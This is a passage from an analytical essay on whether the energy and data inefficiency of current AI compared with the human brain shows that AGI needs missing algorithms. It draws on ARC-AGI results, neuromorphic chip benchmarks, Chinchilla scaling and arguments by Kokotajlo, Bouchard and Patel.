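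Better methods can lower costs even without better chips. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 a task. The third-placed team in 2025 scored about the same at more than 5,000 times the cost, although it was tested on private tasks and the program on public ones.

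Greater ability sometimes makes a machine cheaper to run. The third version of the test puts the system in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 38.6% for about $48,000 with medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,000 with maximum effort. The extra reasoning let it finish the games in fewer actions, which saved more than the reasoning cost. When ARC Prize used a setup that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, the model scored 99.9% for $19,000.

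New models don't always make the same ability cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, the new model needs a third as many tokens, so a task costs about the same and the results are slightly better. It also matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. But on a broader set of tests, it costs more than its predecessor for the same score, because it doesn't save enough tokens to offset the higher price.

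All of these figures are prices or estimates based on prices, which reflect chips, staff and any profit or loss as well as electricity, so a 390-fold fall in price doesn't mean that energy use fell 390-fold. Prices are still the right measure for the affordability claim, because employers compare them with wages.

For some professional work, AI already passes that comparison easily. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 completed well-specified office tasks at less than 1% of what industry experts would cost, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The tasks came from 44 occupations, and the model matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. If a person had to redo the other 29%, the total would be about 30% of the human cost, and the wages for redoing that work would far exceed the cost of the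 model's electricity.

### When a high price is worth paying

A machine can be worth running even if it costs more per hour than a person. Suppose an AGI that costs $2,000 an hour spends 50 hours, at a total cost of $100,000, looking for a flaw in a widely used cipher, and finds one that experts have missed for years.

The hourly cost is 80 times the $25 limit. But $100,000 would pay for only 4,000 hours of work at $25 an hour, or two years for one full-time employee, and the experts in this example have already spent longer than that without success. Cost per hour is a poor guide when the machine can do something people have tried and failed to do.

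Some work has to be done only once. A shop needs a cashier every hour it is open, but once someone has written a proof, designed a chip or found a flaw in a cipher, the result can be copied for nothing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied their $25 limit to AI that does ordinary work in bulk, and wrote that cost is irrelevant to an exceptional task that has to be done only once. An AGI that cost thousands of dollars an hour would therefore be too expensive for most jobs but could still transform research.

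Some of that research could go into making the AGI cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that even superhuman chip designers could quickly make chips much more energy-efficient, because of the physical limits of transistors. But those limits apply to the energy per operation, and an expensive AGI could also look for algorithms that need fewer operations.

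## Whether the energy gap shows that algorithms are missing

Cheap electricity would make an inefficient machine affordable without giving it any ability it lacks. The missing-algorithms claim is about abilities, and its advocates treat the energy gap as a symptom. They argue that a system that needs thousands of times more energy than a person to learn the same things is probably missing a principle, and that there will eventually be something it can't do as a result.

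A schoolroom example shows why this is plausible. One pupil learns long multiplication, which takes a page of rules and some practice. Another instead memorises the answers to all 810,000 multiplications of two three-digit numbers. This takes far more effort, and the pupil still can't multiply four-digit numbers. Both problems come from not knowing the method, so a teacher who saw only the effort could have predicted that the pupil would be unable to multiply larger numbers.

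Training one large model takes about 14,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in its first 20 years. If the model is like the second pupil, it will fail on problems unlike those in its training data. But the comparison supports this conclusion only if most of the gap comes from the model's algorithms, rather than from its chips or from how much it has to learn. The missing principle must also affect what the model can do, as well as how much energy it uses. Even then, it would put AGI out of reach only if developers couldn't make up for it with more computing or another method.

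### What the advocates of brain-inspired AI claim

Some work that appears to support this argument only argues for more energy-efficient AI. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, compare the structure, signals and learning of brains with those of AI systems, and recommend "biologically informed engineering". They want AI to be efficient, equitable and environmentally responsible. These goals would be good reasons to borrow from the brain even if AGI could be built on ordinary chips.

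Chiel and colleagues also write mainly about saving energy, but they make two further claims. First, they doubt that language models will lead to AGI, because they regard these models as programs for rapid statistical prediction. That objection would apply equally to a language model that ran on 20 watts. Second, they discuss *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. They call the progress it describes "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures" because of the energy it would take. If they are right, better chips would remove the obstacle without any new algorithm.

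Zador and colleagues come closest to the full argument. Their paper grew out of a workshop of about 70 people in August 2025, and it lists three gaps in today's AI: it performs badly in the physical world, it stops learning once training ends, and it uses too much energy and data. They call all three architectural and think that scaling alone is unlikely to close them. But they object to high energy use because it limits who can build AI and where it can run, and may make its growth unsustainable. They don't use it as evidence for the other gaps. They also accept that scaling may well keep producing gains, and want alternatives ready whether the current approach stalls in three years or in fifteen.

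In an earlier report on Zador and colleagues' workshop, Jean-Marc Fellous and four others propose a bolder hypothesis, that a machine needs a body to be generally intelligent. They argue this partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. This argument has the same weakness as the one from the brain's 20 watts. Intelligent animals would have evolved bodies whether or not intelligence requires them, because animals need bodies to eat. Fellous and colleagues also say that cutting the energy used in training will take a revolution in hardware.

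Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025), in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*, argue that the energy efficiency of cells suggests living things use algorithms "intrinsically different" from those of computers. A living cell uses a few trillionths of a watt, which would let an Nvidia H100 chip perform only a few operations a second, yet the cell manages gigabits of genetic information. Their experiments, however, are on myosin, the protein that makes muscles contract. Random thermal motion jostles a myosin molecule, which grips when a jolt carries it far enough forward. They estimate that about one jolt in 3,000 is strong enough. This mechanism saves energy in one component, but it doesn't show that a brain learns language by a better method than a computer does.

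### How the brain's methods save energy

Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. In an artificial network, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs normally takes a million multiplications. If 95% of the inputs are zero, a chip that skips them needs only 50,000 and also avoids fetching the parameters it would have multiplied by zero. Ordinary AI chips save much less work this way. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these chips process numbers in large, regular blocks and can't easily skip scattered zeros.

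Sparse firing saves the most energy on hardware that stays idle until a signal arrives. An ordinary camera sends every pixel of an empty corridor many times a second, while an event camera sends a signal only where the brightness changes. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Speck, an event-driven chip that combines sensing and computing, draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip, applies the same idea to networks of artificial neurons that exchange brief signals, or spikes.

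Feedback saves memory. Most AI models pass information forward through a long stack of layers. The brain has at least as many connections running back from higher areas to lower ones as it has running forward, so the same circuits can work on a problem several times. A network that ran ten layers six times would do as much arithmetic as one with 60 layers but would store only a sixth of the parameters. Language models do have a kind of feedback loop, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next.

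Keeping memory beside computation saves most of the energy spent on moving data, which is often the largest part of an ordinary chip's energy use. A synapse stores its own strength, so the brain doesn't have to fetch that value from a separate memory.

The brain also learns continuously, through changes that can occur locally at each synapse. AI developers train networks by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the right answer and sends the error back through every layer to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This requires storing and moving intermediate results from the whole network. Under the simplest biological rule, Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together, so it needs no information from further away. According to Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, the weakness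 of such rules is that a synapse receives no information about whether it helped or hindered the final result. They think the brain overcomes this partly by broadcasting chemicals such as dopamine, which signal reward or punishment to many synapses at once.

Chiel and colleagues add that such chemicals control when and where learning happens, so an animal can learn something new without disturbing what it already knows. Updating an AI model usually requires another round of training.

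These methods differ in what they could add besides lower energy use. A model moved to a chip that places memory beside computation would give the same answers with less electricity. Sparse firing and feedback change how a network computes, but they don't obviously let it do anything new. Continuous learning would let a model keep learning from its own work, which most deployed models can't do. It is the best candidate for a missing principle that would both save energy and make models more capable.

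### Splitting the gap into three factors

An energy gap between two systems is the product of three ratios:

total gap = hardware × algorithm × task

The hardware factor is how much more energy one system uses per operation than another. The algorithm factor is how many more operations it needs to reach the same result. The task factor is how much more it does or learns.

A large model learns dozens of languages and something of every profession, so it might have ten times as much to learn as one person. In that case, the hardware and algorithm factors must multiply to 1,400 to account for the 14,000-fold gap in learning. If the hardware factor is 700 and the algorithm factor is 2, better chips could close nearly the whole gap, and the same model running on them would be no more capable than before. If the algorithm factor is 700 and the hardware factor is 2, the model performs hundreds of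 times more operations than a better learner would, and a better learning principle remains to be found. Only the second split supports the claim that algorithms are missing, and the size of the gap can't be used to choose between them because both produce the same total.

Comparisons between machines show that each kind of gap occurs. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's chip. According to figures collected by Richter and colleagues, the model uses 0.405 joules per token on Loihi when writing for a single user, while the same design uses 10.1 joules on an H100. The Loihi version omits the model's final layer, which slightly lowers its energy use, but hardware still accounts for almost all of the gap of about 25 times. Both versions have the same principles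 and abilities, so the H100's higher energy use doesn't show that the model is missing a principle.

An extreme version of the hardware case involves building a model's parameters permanently into a chip's wiring. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that this would improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude. But for an open model with 120 billion parameters, the simplest way to do this would need at least $6 billion worth of photomasks, the stencils chipmakers use to print circuits.

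Algorithms can cause a large energy gap between language models, even on the same chips. An LSTM, a leading design before the transformer, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, can look back directly at any earlier word. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that, at the scale of a large 2023 training run, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. If the transformer's training took 10 megawatt-hours, the LSTM would have needed about 3,500 to do equally well. The LSTM's higher energy use was a sign of a missing principle, and with the same amount of computing it would have been less capable than the transformer.

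### What would tell the cases apart

Engineers can measure the hardware factor by running the same trained model on two chips. To measure the algorithm factor, they can train two designs on the same chips and data, then count the operations each needs to reach the same score.

It also helps to repeat the comparison at several sizes. A chip that uses ten times as much energy per operation as another should use roughly ten times as much on both small and large jobs, provided both chips are kept equally busy. A gap caused by algorithms can grow with the size of the job. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that all recent algorithmic progress may be worth only a factor of 20 at very small compute budgets, much less than the gain from transformers alone at a large budget. If the energy gap between people and machines widened steadily as the material became harder, that would suggest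 an algorithmic cause.

The savings from hardware and algorithms can't always be separated, because the split can depend on which one engineers change first. Richter and colleagues retrained their model so that most of its internal signals were zero, and projected that it would use 0.075 joules per token on Loihi 2, about 135 times less than the original uses on an H100. If engineers change the chip first, hardware accounts for a factor of 25 and the algorithm for 5.4. If they instead make the model sparse first, and the H100 gains nothing because it can't skip the zeros, the algorithm seems to contribute nothing and hardware accounts for the whole 135. Chiel and colleagues similarly write that many of the brain's methods would have minimal benefit on current AI chips. Counting operations as well as joules avoids some of this confusion.

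Nobody can yet make these measurements on a brain, because its algorithm doesn't run on an Nvidia chip and researchers can't agree on what counts as one of its operations. They could test the claim indirectly by building a learner that uses the brain's rules and running it on ordinary chips. If it learned a broad range of human skills from the same training data with a hundredth of the operations that today's methods use, that would be strong evidence that those methods lack a principle.

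### Large models on brain-like hardware

Neuromorphic systems now run language models, though the models are small by the standards of leading AI companies. The table compares the systems' energy use with that of a busy Nvidia B200, which Chung and colleagues measured running a much larger model.

| System | Parameters | Energy per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 370 million | 0.405 J | Measurements on 24 chips |
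| Loihi 2, sparse model | 370 million | 0.075 J | Projection |
| Spiking model on a reprogrammable chip | 1.5 billion | 0.086 J | Reported power, excluding idle power |
| NorthPole rack | 8 billion | 1 to 3 J | Reported power and speed of the whole rack |
| Nvidia B200, many users | 32 billion | 0.15 J | Measurement of the chip alone |

The B200 used less than half as much energy per token as Loihi 2, although its model was 86 times as large. Loihi is more efficient when serving a single user, because an ordinary chip then can't spread the energy used to fetch the model's parameters across many users. Even then, the size of Loihi's advantage depends on the chip and model it is compared with. A conventional model of 500 million parameters, running on a small Nvidia chip designed for devices such as robots, used 0.79 joules per token, only about twice as much as Loihi.

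An ordinary chip can process many of a prompt's tokens together, so reading a prompt shows the effect of sharing within a single request. In Richter and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary chip, the H100, used 6.1 thousandths of a joule per token on a 500-token prompt, while Loihi used 3.7. On an 8,000-token prompt, the H100 used 1.4 and was more efficient than Loihi.

*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* reports that its reprogrammable chip was 19.8 times as energy efficient as an Nvidia A800, but this comparison needs similar care. The result implies that the A800 used about 1.7 joules per token for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times what the B200 used for a model over 20 times as large. The B200's newer design can't explain such a large difference, so the A800 was probably serving few requests at a time.

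NorthPole, an IBM chip, places memory beside computation, as the brain does. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for 28 users at once, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. That is about 3 joules per token if the 28 users share all three copies, or 1 joule if each copy serves 28. The rack is very fast, but Luo and colleagues' busy server used 0.92 joules per token for a model more than three times the size.

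Other energy results are so far only estimates or simulations. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, built a spiking model with 1.5 billion parameters and estimated its energy use by counting spikes. Their method matched conventional models on tests of language understanding but was clearly worse at predicting text. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted a conventional 4-billion-parameter model into a 5-billion-parameter one that can run on spikes. It kept more than 95% of the original's performance on general tests. In a simulation, spikes cut the chip's power use by 46 to 48%.

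These conversions suggest that spikes mainly affect energy use. Switching to spikes lowered SpikingBrain2.0's accuracy by 0.69%, but if spikes were a missing source of intelligence, accuracy should have risen. The test is limited, because conventional training had already produced nearly all of the model's abilities. Zador and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips need algorithms designed for them from the start, and nobody has trained such a system at the scale of today's leading models.

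Memory is one reason. According to the earlier workshop report, neuromorphic chips rely on fast on-chip memory that costs over 20 times as much per bit as ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is slow when a chip requests data in an unpredictable order, as scattered spikes require. The report acknowledges that updating a network in a regular order, layer by layer, may remain the best compromise between cost, speed and efficiency.

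### From inefficiency to inability

Even if much of the energy gap does come from missing algorithms, it might not limit what a machine can do. The LSTM in the earlier example would have done equally well with 352 times as much computing. A missing algorithm makes an ability impossible only if no amount of computing can make up for it, or if the amount needed is more than anyone can supply.

Machines have succeeded at intellectual tasks while using far more resources than people. Deep Blue did so in chess, and OpenAI's o3 did so on the first ARC-AGI test, at about 900 times the price of human work. High costs therefore do not show that a machine is unable to do a task.

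On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

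This result is hard to explain if the model has only memorised answers, since nobody had the answer to memorise. But it came from a mathematician and a model working together, and Alpöge chose much of the direction. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a program can check a proof step by step. A system can therefore make up for a lack of insight by using more energy to try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work.

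A scientist choosing a research question or a head teacher reorganising a school has no such checker. The results may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether they are good. Even in this case, the proof came without a paper explaining it. The missing principle could therefore be something like judgement, and a success in mathematics would not reveal that it was missing. But advocates of the argument from energy would still have to show that whatever weakens a model's judgement also makes its training use so much energy.

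Physical tasks are a clearer weakness. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The test scenes had different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

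In a different simulated test, the weakness was mainly in handling objects. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that four leading models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

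The testers also removed parts of the control system one at a time, which gives the argument from inefficiency some of its best support. Without feedback on how far each movement had strayed from the plan, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time taken rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Losing this feedback made the system both less capable and more wasteful. The two effects don't always occur together, since removing information about depth also cut success to 80% but shortened the average attempt.

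GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the same pattern as the feedback test. Letting the model keep its hidden reasoning between steps raised its score and lowered its cost, so a high cost can mean that a method lacks something. But in both cases, engineers could supply what was missing with ordinary software, and the model still ran on conventional chips.

Rapid progress in robotics also casts doubt on a deep barrier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems on a range of tests. On five of these tests, the best system now does 43% of the tasks reliably, succeeding at least four times in five. Three months earlier the figure was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%. General language models now hold the top two places in the paper's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the machines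 are slow.

### What each side can claim

Advocates of the missing-algorithms claim correctly point out that most deployed models don't keep learning from experience as people do, and that the best language models still fail at many physical tasks. The history of LSTMs and transformers shows that a field can spend years on a method that needs hundreds of times more computing than a better one. A large energy gap is therefore a good reason to look for better algorithms.

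The energy gap is weak evidence that AGI depends on finding missing algorithms. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from algorithms, and differences between chips alone can account for a factor of 25 or more. Even if a principle is missing, arguing that this puts AGI far off requires showing that AGI needs the principle and that engineers won't find it soon. The robot results count directly against AGI only under definitions that include physical work. They would also count against it under the plain definition if the workshop report's hypothesis about bodies were correct.

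Defenders of current methods can argue that energy-hungry systems keep acquiring abilities that critics doubted. But they can't credit this to scaling alone, because developers also keep changing their algorithms and may already be supplying the missing principles one by one. Robotics offers a test within the next year. Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September 2026, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test by late 2027, for about $12 each. If language models on ordinary chips reach that level, it will be much harder to argue that their energy use shows they can't deal with the physical world.

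## Learning from fewer examples

Kokotajlo rejects most arguments from the brain's efficiency, but he thinks there could be a good one about data efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to reach a given skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses driving as an example in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn. Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience.

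A learner can need very few examples and still use a lot of energy. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. But its runs cost about $17,000 to $48,000. If electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up only 1% of the cheapest run's cost, that run used about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a human brain for almost ten years.

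A system can use little energy and still need many examples. Suppose a simple spam filter learns from a million labelled emails in ten minutes on a 50-watt laptop. It uses about 8 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 25 minutes, but a person could learn to recognise spam from a few dozen emails. More efficient chips would reduce the filter's energy use without reducing the number of emails it needs.

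### Kokotajlo's version of the argument

A bad version of the argument, Kokotajlo writes, says only that people learn from much less data than machines and that anyone who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would be in trouble too, yet aeroplanes work. The better version has to show that transformative AI needs human-level data efficiency and that engineers won't achieve it soon:

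1. Transformative AI has to do work for which there is little data, such as managing corporations, leading armies and designing new chips. By the time a slow learner had enough experience, its skills would be out of date, or it would have made many expensive mistakes.
2. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines as data-efficient as people, without success.
3. Neural networks need less data as they grow, but on the current trend they would still need more than people even if they were a few orders of magnitude larger.
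4. Computers could search for a better way to learn, but evolution's search took so long that a few orders of magnitude more computing would probably not be enough.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up claims that would persuade him if they were true, but he had not checked them, and some seemed false to him, though he didn't say which. His comparison with flight suggests two doubts. Data efficiency might be unnecessary, as a bird's energy efficiency was for aircraft, which would undermine premise 1. Or it might be easier to achieve than it looks, as flight control was, which would undermine premises 2 to 4. He also argued that engineers can search faster than evolution did, which counts against premise 4.

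Premise 2 has another weakness. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI companies have had little reason to use data sparingly, because internet text was plentiful and using more of it was usually cheaper than learning more from each page.

### AlphaStar and the case against scaling

In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in essays on the Effective Altruism Forum that an AGI must be at least as data-efficient as a person, and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. Another essay on the forum, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, illustrates the gap with a model that may need 1,000 photos of bananas to recognise them 91% of the time, whereas people often learn a concept from one or two examples.

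Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first had to imitate human games because StarCraft II was too complex to learn from scratch. By Bouchard's count, it then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. To make the comparison favor AlphaStar, Bouchard assumed a human professional had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That is about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

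*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recalculates AlphaStar's practice from DeepMind's paper as about 13,300 years, which lowers the ratio of AI to human practice to around 580. But it also says that a person can become competitive in well under a year of play, which would put the ratio above 13,000. The ratio is large either way, and it depends more on the estimate of human practice than on the correction to AlphaStar's.

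Bouchard argued that more computing could not make up for this, partly because it would take too much energy. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that another increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another reason was that much of the data doesn't exist, since hardly anyone records therapy sessions or private business negotiations. The world also keeps changing. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its few hundred top opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar could not learn from them.

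Part of the supporting evidence is now out of date. Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, and that language models were certain to fail ARC-AGI-2, a test on which the best AI systems then scored below 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The points about missing data and a changing world don't depend on those examples.

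### What follows from the definition

Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what a system knows at the start, how much relevant experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if one student needs ten practice problems to reach the same mark that another reaches after ten million, the first is more intelligent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that measuring skill alone would be misleading, because developers with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill.

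ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects definitions based on economically valuable work. Its definition sets no limit on energy use, so a machine that learned as quickly as a person would meet it even if it drew a gigawatt.

ARC Prize makes human-level data efficiency part of its definition of AGI. A machine that could do every existing job as well as a person after being trained on a million examples of each might be an AGI by the plain definition, but not by ARC Prize's.

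The number of examples a machine needs matters under the plain definition too, because intellectual work includes learning new jobs and keeping up as jobs change. A machine that needed a million worked examples to handle next year's tax law could not do everything an accountant does. How much data efficiency AGI needs therefore depends on how much work involves problems that developers could not have trained it for. Bouchard thinks nearly all occupations involve such problems. Patel thinks it varies by job, and that developers can cover common office tasks by training on them. He counts software engineering among the jobs that often involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would also bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI complements their work.

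### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child may have heard about 100 million words by age 13, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Those tokens equal roughly 10 trillion words, or 100,000 times as many as the child heard. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures work out to five. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, at 2,000 an hour, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

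One objection is that children also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, about the largest used for an open model, contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this count, the child receives 15 times as much data as the model.

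But Patel and Byrnes both point out that people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes also notes that today's models train on images as well as text, so a count that includes what a child sees should also include the images a model trains on.

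In response to another objection, that people start with knowledge from evolution, Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings and goals of the learning process than its results. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel also asks why a model needs so much data for each further skill after its general training, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

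Prior knowledge clearly speeds up learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects, people took more than 20 minutes. Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned from scratch, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for. The experiment can't separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood, but it shows that comparing an experienced person with an untrained network exaggerates the difference in how well they learn.

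The model also learns about far more subjects than the child. If it learned 1,000 times as much, it would still need 100 times as much text for each thing it learned.

### How far size can help

Patel tests Kokotajlo's third premise with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

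L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the losses caused by limited size and limited data. When developers divide a computing budget between the two in the best way, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same total loss with a larger data term. It would need only this share of the original data:

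(1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

With the study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, even an infinitely large model would need about 12% as much text, which Patel rounds to a tenth. That reduction would not close a 100,000-fold gap, or even a 100-fold one.

This supports the third premise for current types of model. It also limits how much of the gap the brain's size can explain, even though the brain may have 15 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. However, the Chinchilla researchers fitted the formula to models much smaller than today's, and it describes how well a trained model predicts text, not how quickly it learns something new.

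### Experiments with little data

The BabyLM Challenge tests whether language models can learn from as little text as children do. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the standard contests and adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may go through the text up to ten times, but the standard contests don't limit computing. Entrants can therefore use as much energy as they like to make up for the shortage of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says the challenge mainly compares models on grammar. It is therefore a narrow test of learning from little text, and a model could do well in it without being able to hold a child's side of a conversation.

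Puzzles test something closer to reasoning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, with no internet text. After an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, the model solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The card is rated at 575 watts, so it used at most about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 hours. Today's methods can learn some abstract rules from very little data, though people still find these puzzles much easier.

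Models trained on trillions of tokens can learn quickly from what is in their prompt. A leading model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example. ARC-AGI-3 measures this kind of learning by counting actions. ARC Prize hoped this would allow the first formal comparison of human and machine learning efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the square of the ratio of human actions to machine actions. If a good human player needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%.

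GPT-6 Astra's results on this test are the best evidence so far that a machine can match human data efficiency on new tasks. ARC Prize observed that it worked out each game's rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, and used them to plan. But the score counts only actions in the new game, not the enormous amount of training that came before. GPT-6 Astra may be like an experienced player who picks up a new game in minutes. That prior knowledge counts against it under Chollet's definition, but not under the plain definition, which requires only that the machine can learn the new task when it has to.

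Learning within a task also depends on memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Forgetting had therefore caused part of what looked like slow learning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up.

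Frieder describes agents that learn after training by keeping notes. They try a few actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files they can consult later. The model's parameters don't change in response to the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single chip for nine hours.

However, an agent has to spend energy rereading its notes, and some skills, such as playing the violin, are hard to put into words. People learn these skills through practice, which changes the brain. Similarly updating a model's parameters from a few experiences, without damaging what it already knows, remains an open problem.

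### Using energy in place of data

Developers who are short of data can often use more computing instead. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, and takes about the same amount of computing. Models can also write new training text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn one document into another on a related subject, then added its output to the original training text. Question answering improved by up to 60% as much as it would have with 20 times as much original text.

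Practice in simulation can reduce the data needed even further. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practising only inside its own model of the game. It was the first system to collect diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours and scored above the human average overall. But it beat the human score in only 15 of them, and in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people.

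Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had needed only 100 real games because it could simulate the other 39,999,900, he would still care about all 40 million. This is a fair objection to calling such a system as efficient a learner as a person, but not to using energy to replace data, since the imagined games require only computing.

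His objection about driving is harder to answer. He says no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. In the same discussion, the post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 than anyone has built could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But it would need over 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's computer.

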